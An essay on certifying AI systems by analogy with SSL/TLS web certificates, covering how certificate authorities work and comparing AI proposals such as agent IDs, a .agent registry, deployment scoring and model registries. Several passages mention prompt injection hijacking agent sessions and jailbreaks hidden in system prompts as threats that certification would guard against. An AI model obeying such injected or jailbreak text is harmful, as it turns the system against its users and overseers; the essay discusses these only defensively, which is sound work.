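# Certifying AI systems on the model of SSL/TLS certificates and independent certificate authorities

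## How web certificates work and what they vouch for

Web browsers use digital certificates to check that they have reached the right site. A certificate is a short signed file that an independent organisation issues after checking the applicant. Several people have proposed a similar scheme for AI, in which an independent issuer would sign a short public statement of what a deployed AI system is and how testers examined it. Anyone dealing with the system could read that statement before relying on it. For example, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that could carry an AI system's safety certifications, and likens them to the certificates behind secure web addresses.

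Web certificates are part of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol used by any web address that begins with "https". TLS grew out of the older Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), and many people still use the old name, hence "SSL/TLS". *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) traces the design to early work on the X.509 certificate standard and to the browser maker Netscape's deployment of SSL in 1995. TLS is meant to authenticate the server, keep traffic confidential and expose any tampering on the way, even if an attacker controls the whole network in between. Certificates serve the first of these aims. Without authentication, the other two would be of little use, because a customer could have a private connection to an impostor.

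### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner gives to anyone. The owner can use the private key to digitally sign a file, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

Signing usually starts from a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash, so the old signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file, but not who the holder is.

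A web certificate ties a public key to a domain name, such as bank.example. It also contains a start date, an expiry date, and the name and signature of a certificate authority, the organisation that checked the applicant. To verify the signature, the browser must have the authority's public key before the visit begins. Browser and operating system makers therefore ship their software with a list of such keys, known as the trust store.

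Each entry in the trust store is a root certificate, which an authority has signed with its own key. This self-signature proves nothing, so a root is trusted only because a software maker chose to include it. The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers. Its rulebook, the *Latest Baseline Requirements*, defines a "publicly-trusted" certificate as one whose root comes with widely available software. Authorities normally use the root key to sign an intermediate certificate, then sign sites' certificates with the intermediate's key, so that they can keep the root key offline.

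### One visit to a bank

Suppose a customer types in the address of a bank, bank.example. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) describes the handshake that opens the connection. The browser sends a fresh random number, a list of the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and its half of a key exchange. The server chooses from the list and returns its own half. Each side combines the two halves into the same secret keys, which an eavesdropper who has seen both halves cannot compute. Everything sent after that is encrypted, but the browser has not yet verified who is running the server.

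The bank's server sends its certificate to the browser, normally together with the intermediate certificate. The browser uses the public key in the intermediate to check the signature on the bank's certificate, then looks in its trust store for a root certificate whose public key verifies the signature on the intermediate. If no chain leads to a root in the store, the browser warns the customer.

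The browser also compares the name in the address bar with the names in the certificate, because a thief may have a valid certificate with a good chain for some other name. Rescorla leaves the rules for this comparison to the designers of the protocols that run on top of TLS. The browser checks the certificate's dates as well. The maximum lifetime was 825 days in 2018 and is 200 days for certificates issued since 15 March 2026. The CA/Browser Forum will cut it to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Shorter lifetimes limit how long an outdated certificate can circulate.

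One hole remains. The bank's server hands a copy of its certificate to every visitor, and an impostor could present the same copy. The server therefore has to prove that it holds the matching private key. Both sides keep a running hash of the handshake,

Hash(M₁ ‖ M₂ ‖ … ‖ Mₙ),

where each M is one message and ‖ means joining them end to end. The server signs the handshake with its private key, and the browser checks the result with the public key in the certificate. Because the messages include the random number that the browser chose a moment ago, a signature from somebody else's earlier visit will not fit. Finally, each side sends a code computed over the whole handshake with the shared secrets, which ties the server's identity to the encryption keys now in use. Only then does the customer's password travel. TLS usually leaves the customer's side unauthenticated, which is why the bank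 still asks for one.

### How an authority checks an applicant

This cryptography shows that the server holds a key that some authority has linked to bank.example. Whether that link is correct depends on what the authority checked before signing, and the industry distinguishes three levels of checking.

Domain validation, the lightest check, establishes that the applicant controls the domain name. An authority may e-mail a random code to an address such as admin@bank.example and wait for somebody to return it. The CA/Browser Forum will withdraw this method in March 2028. The authority may instead ask the applicant to put the code into the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's public directory of names.

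Let's Encrypt, an authority run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, automated the whole exchange. Its *How It Works* describes how a program on the applicant's web server creates an account key pair and asks for a certificate, and Let's Encrypt answers with a challenge. In the most common type, according to Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, the program receives a token and must place a file containing the token and a fingerprint of the account key at a set address on the site. Let's Encrypt then looks for the file from several points on the internet, because the check cannot run over HTTPS and an attacker who has hijacked one route to the site will find it much harder to hijack them all.

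Once the check succeeds, the program sends a request containing the public key for the new certificate. It signs the request twice, with the matching private key and with the account key. Let's Encrypt verifies both signatures, issues the certificate and submits it to public logs. Renewal repeats the procedure, and neither side needs a person to take part.

Certificates became free because an authority that only has to confirm control of a name can automate the check, with nobody reading company documents. TechTarget, a technology news outlet, reported that Let's Encrypt built its free service on this minimal check. Automation also makes it practical to repeat the check often, as will be necessary from March 2029, when an authority may rely on a completed domain check for only ten days. That schedule would be a heavy burden for anyone still answering e-mails by hand.

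Organisation validation adds the applicant's legal name and address. The authority verifies them through a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit, or a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. It can use a utility bill to verify the address but not the identity. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*, the authority must also confirm with the organisation that the person making the request is authorised to do so.

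The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026) set separate rules for extended validation. An extended validation certificate identifies a specific legal entity by its name, place of business, jurisdiction of incorporation and registration number, or by other details that single it out. The extra paperwork at higher validation levels puts a verified name in the certificate but does not make the encryption stronger.

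### What the authority vouches for

A domain-validated certificate only ties a public key to a domain. Writing as executive director of the group behind Let's Encrypt, Aas (2015) stressed in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that such a certificate carries no information about a site's reputation, real-world identity or safety. Organisation-validated and extended-validation certificates also identify the certificate holder, but they don't assess the holder's conduct.

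The authority's formal warranty covers its own checks at the time of issue. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, the authority warrants that it had a procedure for verifying that the applicant controlled the domain name or had the right to use it, that it followed this procedure when it issued the certificate, and that its published policy described the procedure accurately. It gives equivalent warranties about how it verified the certificate's other contents. The warranty extends to relying parties, the people and organisations that reasonably act on a valid certificate, but an authority that has kept to the rules may disclaim liability for losses beyond those its own policy specifies.

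Under the CA/Browser Forum's guidelines, an extended validation certificate gives no assurance that the named organisation is actively in business, complies with the law, is trustworthy or honest, or is "safe" to deal with. A secondary purpose of the certificate is to help combat phishing, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a trusted organisation to extract passwords or payments. The verified legal name is meant to make such impersonation harder and give investigators somebody to look for.

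### A fraudulent shop with a valid certificate

A shop at cheap-watches.example that takes card payments and never sends anything can get a valid certificate. Its owner controls the domain, so the shop passes domain validation just as a bank would. When a shopper visits, the browser correctly finds that the chain leads to a trusted root, the name matches, the dates are current and the server holds the key. The connection then encrypts the shopper's card number so that nobody else can read it on its way to the thief. If the owner sets up a real company, the shop may also pass organisation validation, and the certificate will accurately name the company behind the fraud.

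The certificate does protect against a different fraud. The same criminal cannot get one for bank.example without first gaining control of the bank's domain or deceiving an authority, and so cannot easily pose as the bank at its own address. But the criminal can still get a valid certificate for an address that looks similar. Netcraft, an internet security company, listed phypal.com, which was aimed at PayPal customers, and itunes-security.net among deceptive domains with valid certificates.

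Phishing sites often have valid certificates. In the first three months of 2017, Netcraft blocked phishing attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates. Of the phishing sites with a certificate, 96% had a domain-validated one from Let's Encrypt or Comodo. A later study, *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, attributed 85.1% of successful phishing campaigns to HTTPS sites. A valid certificate is therefore a poor way to tell an honest site from a dishonest one, though these figures do not prove that certificates make fraud succeed, because honest sites were also moving to HTTPS in those years.

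People have long disagreed about whether authorities should try to screen out such applicants. Aas argued that authorities are badly placed to do it. They know little about a site's content after they issue its certificate, that content can change much faster than they issue or revoke certificates, and an otherwise honest site may contain one bad page. A rejected applicant can also go to another authority, so screening is only as strict as the laxest authority makes it. Aas also worried that screening could become censorship once every site needed a certificate, and preferred to leave warnings to browsers, whose makers collect far more data on malicious pages. Let's Encrypt did refuse sites that Google's Safe Browsing service had flagged, mainly because many people were uneasy about dropping such checks, but it stopped in January 2019.

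Netcraft disagreed, arguing that automatic checks could combat much of the foreseeable misuse. It has a point about names, because an authority can see the name phypal.com before it signs, even though it may not know what the site will publish next week. For *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, researchers posed as phishers, applied for certificates, and found that authorities were failing to check suspicious names as the rules then required. That is evidence that the authorities' practice was weak more than that the task is impossible, though it also supports what Aas wrote about the laxest authority. The rules have since moved toward Aas's position. On 2 December 2026 the CA/Browser Forum released a version that removes the "High Risk" language, under which authorities had flagged suspicious requests for extra scrutiny.

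The fraudulent shop is still in breach of contract. Every subscriber must promise to use the certificate lawfully and accept that the authority may revoke it immediately for a violation. But somebody has to notice and report the fraud first, and by then the shop has taken its first payments.

### Licence, registration, certification, audit and accreditation

People discussing AI certificates often confuse several kinds of official approval. These are easiest to tell apart by who grants them and what happens to an applicant who is refused.

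| Term | Who acts | What they do | What follows from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public authority, under a law | Permits an activity | Carrying on the activity is unlawful |
| Registration | The operator files details; a registrar records them | Puts the operator on a list, usually without judging quality | The operator stays off the list, which is an offence only where the law makes registration compulsory |
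| Certification | A body other than the applicant | Checks the applicant or its product against a standard and signs a statement | The applicant may carry on without the certificate, and others decide whether to deal with it |
| Audit | An outside examiner | Compares records and conduct with set criteria and reports an opinion | An adverse opinion has no force of its own; its readers decide what to do |
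| Accreditation | A body that oversees certifiers | Approves the certifier, not the thing certified | The certifier's statements lose their standing with those who require accreditation |

The web has close equivalents of four of these. A site owner registers a domain name, and a certificate authority certifies the link between that name and a key. An auditor reports on whether the authority's processes comply with the rules, and the authority has to publish the report. Browser makers decide whose roots to ship, which serves as accreditation. No licence is involved, since an ordinary site can lawfully operate without a certificate, and the CA/Browser Forum notes that its requirements bind authorities only once software makers adopt and enforce them. Being refused a certificate can still badly harm a site. Aas expected that, once TLS became the default way to communicate on the web, a site's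 existence would depend on having a certificate.

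## What has been proposed for AI under the name of SSL, TLS or HTTPS

A prominent early proposal for AI was a licence, which an ordinary website does not need. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler, 2023). In July, Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2023) proposed a lighter alternative in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, with public certificates and a register. They warned that mandatory licensing would mainly hold back smaller developers, and they drew on car safety standards and medical regulation, not SSL. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position and called prior government approval of models "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

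The earliest datable explicit comparison with web certificates appears to be from Chan and colleagues in June 2024. They suggested that future software could inspect an AI system's identifier and reject unsafe interactions, "similar to how browsers warn users before visiting websites without valid HTTPS certificates". They also saw HTTPS as a precedent for adoption without a central enforcer, since it became the norm after browser makers, search engines and others pushed for it.

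People who mention SSL or HTTPS in connection with AI do not share a single design, and most mention them only in passing. Dompteurs' *AI Provenance Certificates*, an undated web page on how to show who is behind an AI agent, describes its scheme as "trust infrastructure like SSL certificates for websites". The security company HiddenLayer lists SSL/TLS certificates among established security measures whose principles it says should now apply to AI models. Only one of the main proposals, a text on the European Commission's Futurium site, bases its whole argument on HTTPS.

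### The core idea

The version of the idea that competes with licensing has five features, all of which the web has in some form. An issuer signs a short statement in a standard format, so that software can read it and people can compare it with others. The check is cheap enough to repeat whenever the system changes. The results are public, so that outsiders can spot errors. There are several issuers, all independent of the developers they check. Nobody needs a certificate to build or run a system, and those who deal with an uncertified one decide whether to take the risk.

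That last feature separates certification from licensing. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, makes the same distinction. It thinks a rigorous voluntary scheme could help people navigate the AI market, but it regards mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It considered a mandate for all AI systems impractical because so many products and processes may come to contain AI.

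The low cost of SSL/TLS certificates is harder to reproduce for AI. Whether an issuer of AI certificates could keep costs down by automating its checks, as Let's Encrypt does, depends on what it certifies, and the proposals differ widely on that.

### Four things to certify

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide loan applications, and the model rejects one. A certificate could cover any of four things.

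| What the certificate covers | What it would state | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its properties | This model got a certain score on a certain test of loan decisions | Whether the bank is running that model |
| The agent and the party answerable for it | This agent acts for this bank | Whether the agent decides well |
| A single output | This model produced this refusal at this time | Whether the refusal was right |
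| Permission for an output to take effect | This refusal met set conditions and may go into the bank's records | Whether those were the right conditions |

### Models and their properties

Many developers publish their models on public hubs with a model card, which describes the model's intended use, test results and risks. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that users have to trust these cards, since nothing prevents a publisher from lying in them.

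Signing the model solves part of this problem. The publisher computes a hash of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) and signs the hash. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that it came from that publisher and that nobody altered it on the way. HiddenLayer had this kind of signature in mind. Certificate authorities also see a market here. Sectigo's *Why we should start code signing LLM models* urges manufacturers to sign the small models inside their devices, and DigiCert's *Trust AI with proof, not assumption* advertises signed models, agent identities and signed content, though these are vendors' claims.

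If a model card is false, the publisher's signature on it only proves who made the false statement. To back up the card, someone other than the publisher would have to run the tests and sign the results together with the hash of the weights, and an AI certificate would add this second signature.

### Agents and the people behind them

Chan and colleagues proposed identifying each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. Sessions with the same model can behave quite differently, for example if one user has given harmful instructions or an attacker has hijacked the session by prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the system reads).

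Each instance would carry an ID made up of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier, in its simplest version *system_identifier:instance_identifier*, would specify the system and the session. The attributes would contain information about the instance or link to it. For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggested a system card (a model card for a whole system), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. If a user trained the system further, the new version would get its own system identifier, because its behaviour may have changed.

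An ID is only useful if it withstands three kinds of attack. An attacker might alter it in transit, which TLS already guards against. An attacker might also write a false ID in the name of a reputable deployer, the organisation that runs the system. Deployers can counter this by signing their IDs and having a trusted third party vouch for their public keys. Or an attacker might copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different system, much as an impostor can copy a bank's web certificate. Chan and colleagues suggested countering this by cryptographically binding the ID to each output, for instance with C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from.

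Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever wrote the ID. Chan and colleagues set aside the questions of whether to trust the writer and whether the attributes are accurate, which are central to a certification scheme. In their basic version the deployer writes the ID, so a genuine signature could accompany an outdated description. They noted that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card since the first release. They suggested regular audits as a remedy.

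One of their scenarios does include outside certification. A user wants to pass sensitive information to another person's agent. A trusted third party, such as an auditor or the deployer, searches the running agent's interaction history for prompt injections and adds a certification to the agent's ID if it finds none. The drawback is that the third party sees the whole history. An auditor could instead run behavioural tests on the agent and link the results to the ID.

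Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, especially where agents make large payments or contact people. They said a service might limit how many requests it accepts from agents without an ID, but should still let those agents in. They suggested an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt for people who run agents on their own machines. They also worried that agents with IDs might deal mainly with each other, which would leave users little choice but to use agents with IDs.

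In *A critical and timely question*, Dyson focuses more on an AI's owner than on the session. An AI cannot go to prison, so Dyson would link it to people or organisations who can bear the consequences of what it does. Dyson was the founding chair of ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, and discloses advising the Agent Community Foundation. The foundation hopes to run a new domain ending, .agent, where owners of public-facing AI agents would register them and accept requirements on transparency and liability.

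The .edu domain is a precedent, since its holders have to be educational institutions, whereas .org is open to anyone who pays. Dyson compares the registry's intended role to that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which holds public companies to account through external audits and similar means. Dyson would also require liability insurance, arguing that an insurer with money at stake is a better judge than a marketing firm.

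The foundation planned to apply for .agent in ICANN's 2026 round for new domain endings, the first since 2012, in which community bids can avoid an auction. Applications were due on 12 August, with a decision likely in 2027, and Dyson put the cost of applying at $500,000 or more. Hugging Face, Oracle and several other technology companies supported the bid, but OpenAI and the other big-name developers had not when Dyson wrote. Balazs Nemethi, the foundation's founder, warned that a company that won .agent at auction would probably control "the naming layer for every AI agent on the internet". That seems too strong, since developers could still use other endings, though consumers might well come to look for .agent.

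Unlike most domain registries, the .agent registry would vet applicants before giving them a name. Visitors could therefore learn more from an ordinary domain-validated certificate for a .agent address than from one for a .com address, and browsers would need no new type of certificate. But the vetting would apply to the name and its owner, and the owner could later change the model behind the address.

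*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how to trace responsibility for a single act. A legal entity, which the paper calls an A-corp, would sign every action it takes. After a network intrusion, an investigator would identify the digital token that authorised it, then follow the chain of delegation back to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and the human in charge of it. The investigator would not have to decide whether "the same" AI had persisted over time.

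### Single outputs

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a certificate for every answer a model gives, containing a timestamp and hashes of the query, response and model weights, all attested by secure hardware. A court could use it to establish which model produced a disputed piece of medical advice. The certificate is more like a receipt than a web certificate because it records what has already happened, whereas a browser checks a bank's certificate before the customer sends a password. It also contains no assessment of the answer's quality, so a wrong answer would still have a valid hash.

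### Permission for an output to take effect

*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, subtitled "The HTTPS of AI Governance", is a user's contribution to Futurium, a site hosted by the European Commission. It is not Commission policy. It was online by 19 June 2026, when another user replied to it.

The contributor separates computing an output from putting it into effect. In the loan example, the bank's model could compute a refusal, but the refusal would have no effect until it was entered in the bank's database. A separate "Authority Plane" would hold a key or token needed to make that entry. It would release the key only if the model belonged to an approved class, the purpose was still authorised, and circumstances such as the time and the jurisdiction met the rules. The contributor prefers this to software that only advises, because a badly written or malicious application can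 ignore advice but cannot act without the key.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a more exact version of such a check. Someone first writes the policy as a formal specification and translates it into polynomial constraints. Before acting, an agent must supply a compact certificate showing that the action satisfies these constraints. In some versions, the verifier can check the certificate without seeing the private data behind it. The method suits rules that can be stated precisely, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients. A requirement that loan refusals be fair would be much harder to specify.

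Browsers still depend on certificate authorities, so HTTPS only moved trust from the network to a limited number of organisations. The Futurium contributor therefore overstates its effect by claiming that it "made trust unnecessary" by replacing it with proof. The Authority Plane would move trust in much the same way, because somebody would have to approve the classes of model and write the conditions.

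The reply, from a user named Remy Wehrung, accepts HTTPS as a starting point but objects to copying its central authorities. Wehrung asks whether the root authority for AI would be public or private, who would pay for it, and whether a private consortium, an international board or the Commission would govern it. Wehrung also warns that whoever held the keys would attract attackers, lobbying and pressure from foreign governments. Wehrung would replace the authority with a decentralised ledger, a database that many organisations maintain jointly, and write the conditions into it as programs that no single member could change. European institutions, research bodies and companies would share the funding and control, and could build on open-source software from the Linux Foundation.

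Any scheme with issuers has to answer Wehrung's questions, and a ledger does not remove them. The members would still have to agree on who may join and who writes the first rules, and a rule that no member can change alone is also slow to correct. The ledger also could not show whether a test result was true when it was entered. The web addressed a similar weakness by keeping its certificate authorities and watching them more closely. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* traces Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look for wrongly issued certificates, to the 2011 break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar.

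### AI Deployment Authorisation

The most elaborate certificate comes from Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a proposal from January 2026. It covers a deployment, for example one AI system performing one clinical function in a given hospital, together with its data, its human oversight and its shutdown controls. The deployment gets five scores from 0 to 100:

- risk, the likelihood and severity of harm
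- alignment, how well the system's behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and regulations
- externality, the effects on third parties
- control, how reliably people can override or stop the system
- auditability, how complete and reliable its records are

Each jurisdiction sets a threshold for each score and each field of use. If sᵢ is a score and τᵢ its threshold, the standard rule for high-risk uses is to approve the deployment only if

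sᵢ ≥ τᵢ for every i from 1 to 5.

If every threshold were 70, a hospital system with 95 on four scores and 60 on control would fail, because a high score cannot make up for a low one. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. Saparning defines risk as expected harm, so, taken literally, a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. The rule works only if the definition is changed so that a high score means low risk, and the definition of externality needs the same correction.

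A deployment that passes receives a signed certificate with its permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date, revocation status and a hash of the evidence file behind the decision. Revocations go into public logs modelled on Certificate Transparency.

Saparning's certificate is close to a web certificate in form but has the effect of a licence. Saparning calls it a "license to operate", with the airworthiness certificates of aircraft among the main precedents, and a deployment that fails "may not be legally operated". In Saparning's timetable, insurers would first refuse to cover uncertified systems in places such as hospitals and power grids in 2026 and 2027, and regulators would write the thresholds into their rules between 2027 and 2029. Until then, an operator could lawfully run an uncertified system if it could afford to go without the insurance.

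### How the proposals compare with the core idea

| Proposal | Short standard statement | Cheap check | Public results | Several independent issuers | No permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Partly: a short identifier with links to longer documents | Yes for the ID, unclear for certifications attached to it | Partly: visible to those who deal with the system, with some details hidden | Possible, but not required | Yes |
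| Dyson | Partly: a recognisable name, but no fixed list of facts yet | No, especially if registration requires insurance | Yes, as a public registry | No: one registry | Yes |
| Futurium | No: a key released for each output | Depends on the conditions | Not specified | Not specified | No: outputs need approval to take effect |
| Saparning | Yes | No: five scores and a file of evidence | Partly: public logs | No: a single scoring system | No, once the law requires it |

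Chan and colleagues come closest to the core idea, but they mainly describe a container that could hold either a certificate from an independent issuer or a deployer's description of its own product. Dyson's registry would be independent of the large AI companies and voluntary for developers, but it would be a single gatekeeper. Saparning presents the single gatekeeper as a commercial advantage and lists among the benefits to whoever runs the system "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents", which developers would pay.

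The proposal by Grabowicz and colleagues is the closest match to SSL in its low cost and public results, though it was not based on SSL. They proposed automated tests that would lead to certificates in a public register. However, a government office would run the tests, and some systems would need its approval before going on the market.

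## What an AI certificate would disclose

The proposal by Grabowicz and colleagues is also the fullest published design for the contents of an AI certificate. They wrote it in 2023 in response to an NTIA request for comments and later rewrote it around an open global standard for exchanging information about AI systems. The proposal's main document is the AI card, a structured public summary of an AI system and its test results. The card combines a model card with a datasheet (a description of the training data) and adds information on how the system reaches its decisions and how it affects people. A public register holds the cards, and developers can also earn an optional certificate through the register's tests.

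### Standard measures for each use

The design starts from intended use, a concept the US Food and Drug Administration applies to drugs and medical devices. The same model can retouch holiday photos or rank job applicants, and only the second use deserves much scrutiny. Minimal-risk systems would not be registered. A limited-risk system would need only a register entry stating its intended use. A high-risk system, such as one used for hiring, would need a card. The company would also have to advertise the system for the use it registered.

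For each high-risk use, a regulator called an AI office would choose standard measures, and every system registered for that use would report them. One measure for hiring is demographic disparity, the association between who gets selected and which legally protected group they belong to. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If a system selects 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio is 21/30 = 0.7, so the process is suspect.

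Standard measures would also help people who go to court. Under US employment law, an employer can defend a practice that causes a disparity by showing a business need for it. A rejected applicant can still win by pointing to another practice that meets the same need with less disparity, but applicants seldom have the information to do so. If a register showed that one hiring system had a much higher disparity than two others of similar accuracy, an applicant rejected by that system could cite the other two as alternatives.

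Some measures, such as those of input influence, would need more computation. They estimate how strongly each piece of information affects a system's decisions. A bank's lending model may never receive an applicant's race but still depend heavily on postal code, which can act as a proxy for race. If one bank's model relies on postal codes far more than its competitors' models do, the AI office has a reason to investigate. Averaging these influences over many decisions makes systems easy to compare, but it works poorly for images, where the important pixels are in a different place each time. Developers can also manipulate these measures, so the AI office could not accept them without checking.

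The developer would test its own system first and put the results on the card. The register's automated tests would come next. The office would pay for the register and the testing software, and the developer would pay to run its system during the tests. Full external audits would be rarer, and the developer could not refuse one. The office would order them at random for large-scale, high-risk systems, or when it had evidence of wrongdoing. If the developer and the auditor got different results from the same public test data, one of them would have made a mistake or the developer would have invented its figures. Matching results would be less conclusive, since the developer might have trained the system on the public data.

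In the rewritten version, each jurisdiction's AI office keeps its own register and chooses its own measures, but all the offices share common data formats, which any office can extend, and identifiers that work across registers, like those used worldwide in finance. This would let conflicting laws coexist. In April 2025, for example, a US executive order set out to eliminate liability for practices that disadvantage a group without openly singling it out (disparate impact). A US office might therefore drop demographic disparity from its cards while a European office kept it, and a buyer could still see that both cards described the same system.

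Certificates would reward developers for good results that no law requires. For example, a certificate could state that a system's scientific references are 99% accurate, or that a hiring system ranks in the top 15% for low demographic disparity.

Neither certificate is quite ready for an issuer to sign. A reference can be genuine and still not support the sentence it follows, so somebody has to define "accurate". The size of the test also matters. Ten errors in 1,000 references give an accuracy of 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The hiring certificate has a different weakness, because it depends on which other systems are on the register. A system that ranks 15th of 100 is in the top 15%. If ten better systems then join the register, it ranks 25th of 110 and falls outside the top 20%, although it hasn't changed. An issuer could avoid this by dating the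 ranking or by certifying the ratio itself.

### What the public sees and what only the government sees

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a very different division of information, in which each country would keep a registry of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. A developer would have to register a model before its public release if, for example, training had taken at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold would be 10²³ for models with certain high-risk abilities or training data, such as those relating to biological weapons.

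| Subject | What the developer would report | What the proposal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Legal name, registration number, contacts, model version, release date and which parts of the model are open | Revenue, ownership and major clients, unless a government chose to ask |
| Size and design | Number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), general type of design, number and types of layers | Precise configuration |
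| Training | Total computation to within 10%, amount of data to within 5%, and types of data, such as text or genetic sequences | Sources and copyright status of the data |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider | Locations of data centres |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests the developer has run, including attempts to get around safeguards | A duty to run any particular test |
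| Use | Purpose in plain language, main alternative uses, and plans for monitoring after release | Direct monitoring by the government |

Only approved government officials would see these entries. The public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model.

McKernon and colleagues argued for secrecy on several grounds, including that competitors could copy an unusual design, saboteurs could use the address of a data centre, and test results might show an attacker which dangerous abilities to look for. These are good reasons to keep some fields confidential. Other reasons are weaker. Developers dislike naming their data sources partly because they could then face lawsuits and criticism, but disclosure is often meant to make such challenges possible. McKernon and colleagues also counted less public scrutiny as a practical advantage of a private registry. That may help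 a government set one up quickly, but an employer choosing between two hiring systems would learn nothing from it about either system.

McKernon and colleagues proposed giving each registered developer a digital certificate and a symbol to display in its products, which they compared to SSL/TLS certificates and the browser padlock. Their registry would set no safety standards and require no tests, so the symbol would show only that the developer had registered the model, much as a domain-validated web certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain name.

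Under the European Union's AI Act, providers must register themselves and their high-risk systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market, according to the European Commission's online guide *Article 49*. The Commission's *Article 71* states that the public will be able to see most of the information. Each entry begins with the provider's name, address and contact details, which the provider must keep up to date. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks some fields that do not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The database therefore holds less information about these systems, which the people affected usually cannot refuse to deal with.

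A provider that judges its own system not to be high-risk must still register it, but with less information than before, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The same amendments postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

An issuer could also disclose different information to different people. Chan and colleagues gave the example of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. It may contain private information about the user, but it may also contain a jailbreak, a text designed to make the model ignore its safeguards. Someone dealing with the system needs to know about the jailbreak but should not see the rest of the prompt. As with prompt injections, an issuer could read everything and certify only that it had found no attack. Chan and colleagues noted that it is hard to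 stop a recipient from passing information on, so the issuer would have to keep the prompt to itself.

### Identity, process and behaviour

How much an issuer needs to see depends on what it is asked to sign. The fields in these proposals cover identity (which system this is and who runs it), process (how the developer made and tested it), and behaviour (what it does in use).

Identity is the easiest disclosure to check. An issuer can look up the operator in a company register, as certificate authorities already do for organisation validation. A model's name is too vague to identify it. "GPT-3" originally covered eight models, and McKernon and colleagues cited a count of more than fifty by 2024. A hash of the weights identifies one version without revealing the weights. A short system prompt needs more care, because an outsider could hash guesses until one matched. Adding a long, secret random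 string to the prompt before hashing prevents this. An operator that rents a model over the internet never holds the weights, so it would need the developer's help to get a hash. Verifying that the operator is really running the hashed model is a separate technical problem.

An outsider mostly has to rely on the developer's records of how a system was built. An auditor can still cross-check some claims, for example by estimating the computation used in training from the hardware and how long it ran, or by repeating a test that the developer reports. Confirming that something did not happen, such as training on stolen medical records, is much harder. An issuer that has inspected a list of datasets should therefore certify that it inspected the list, not that the list is complete.

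Outsiders can check behaviour more easily, because anyone who can send test cases to a system can measure its error rate without seeing its weights or training data. Privacy is then a bigger obstacle than the developer's secrecy. A tester can't calculate the disparity between men and women without knowing which applicants are women, and information about ethnicity or disability is even more sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Lewis Silkin reports, though, that legislators rejected a looser test and allowed this use only where strictly necessary.

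*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which compares certificates for AI agents to SSL certificates, proposes as a minimum requirement that a certificate contain only claims that someone can establish with current science. It suggests listing the tools an agent can use, how far it may act without human approval, and how it handles sensitive information. But it may be impossible to give a useful limit on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. An issuer could still report, for example, that an agent broke the rule twice in 10,000 trials, provided the issuer also described the trials.

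### A certificate for an invented hiring system

The certificate below is invented, including its companies and figures. It covers Shortlister, a system that scores written job applications. Shortlister's operator fine-tuned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), training it further on a smaller set of examples.

| Field | Entry | Issuer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Example Test House, certificate 0042 | Its own digital signature |
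| Operator | Example Recruitment Ltd, Dublin | Company register |
| System | Shortlister, version 2.3, with hashes of its weights, system prompt and settings | The issuer computed the hashes from the files |
| Scope | Scoring applications in English for customer service jobs in Ireland. Applicants who score 70 or more go on a shortlist, and a recruiter decides whom to interview | Operator's description and a visit to its office |
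| Validity | 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027, unless the issuer revokes it sooner | Issuer's own rules |
| Training | Fine-tuning on 40,000 past applications | Operator's records; the issuer could not rule out other data |
| Test | 4,000 new applications, half from women and half from men; three recruiters rated each one | The issuer ran the test |
| Disparity | Shortlisted 500 of 2,000 men (25%) and 440 of 2,000 women (22%), a ratio of 0.88 | Test results |
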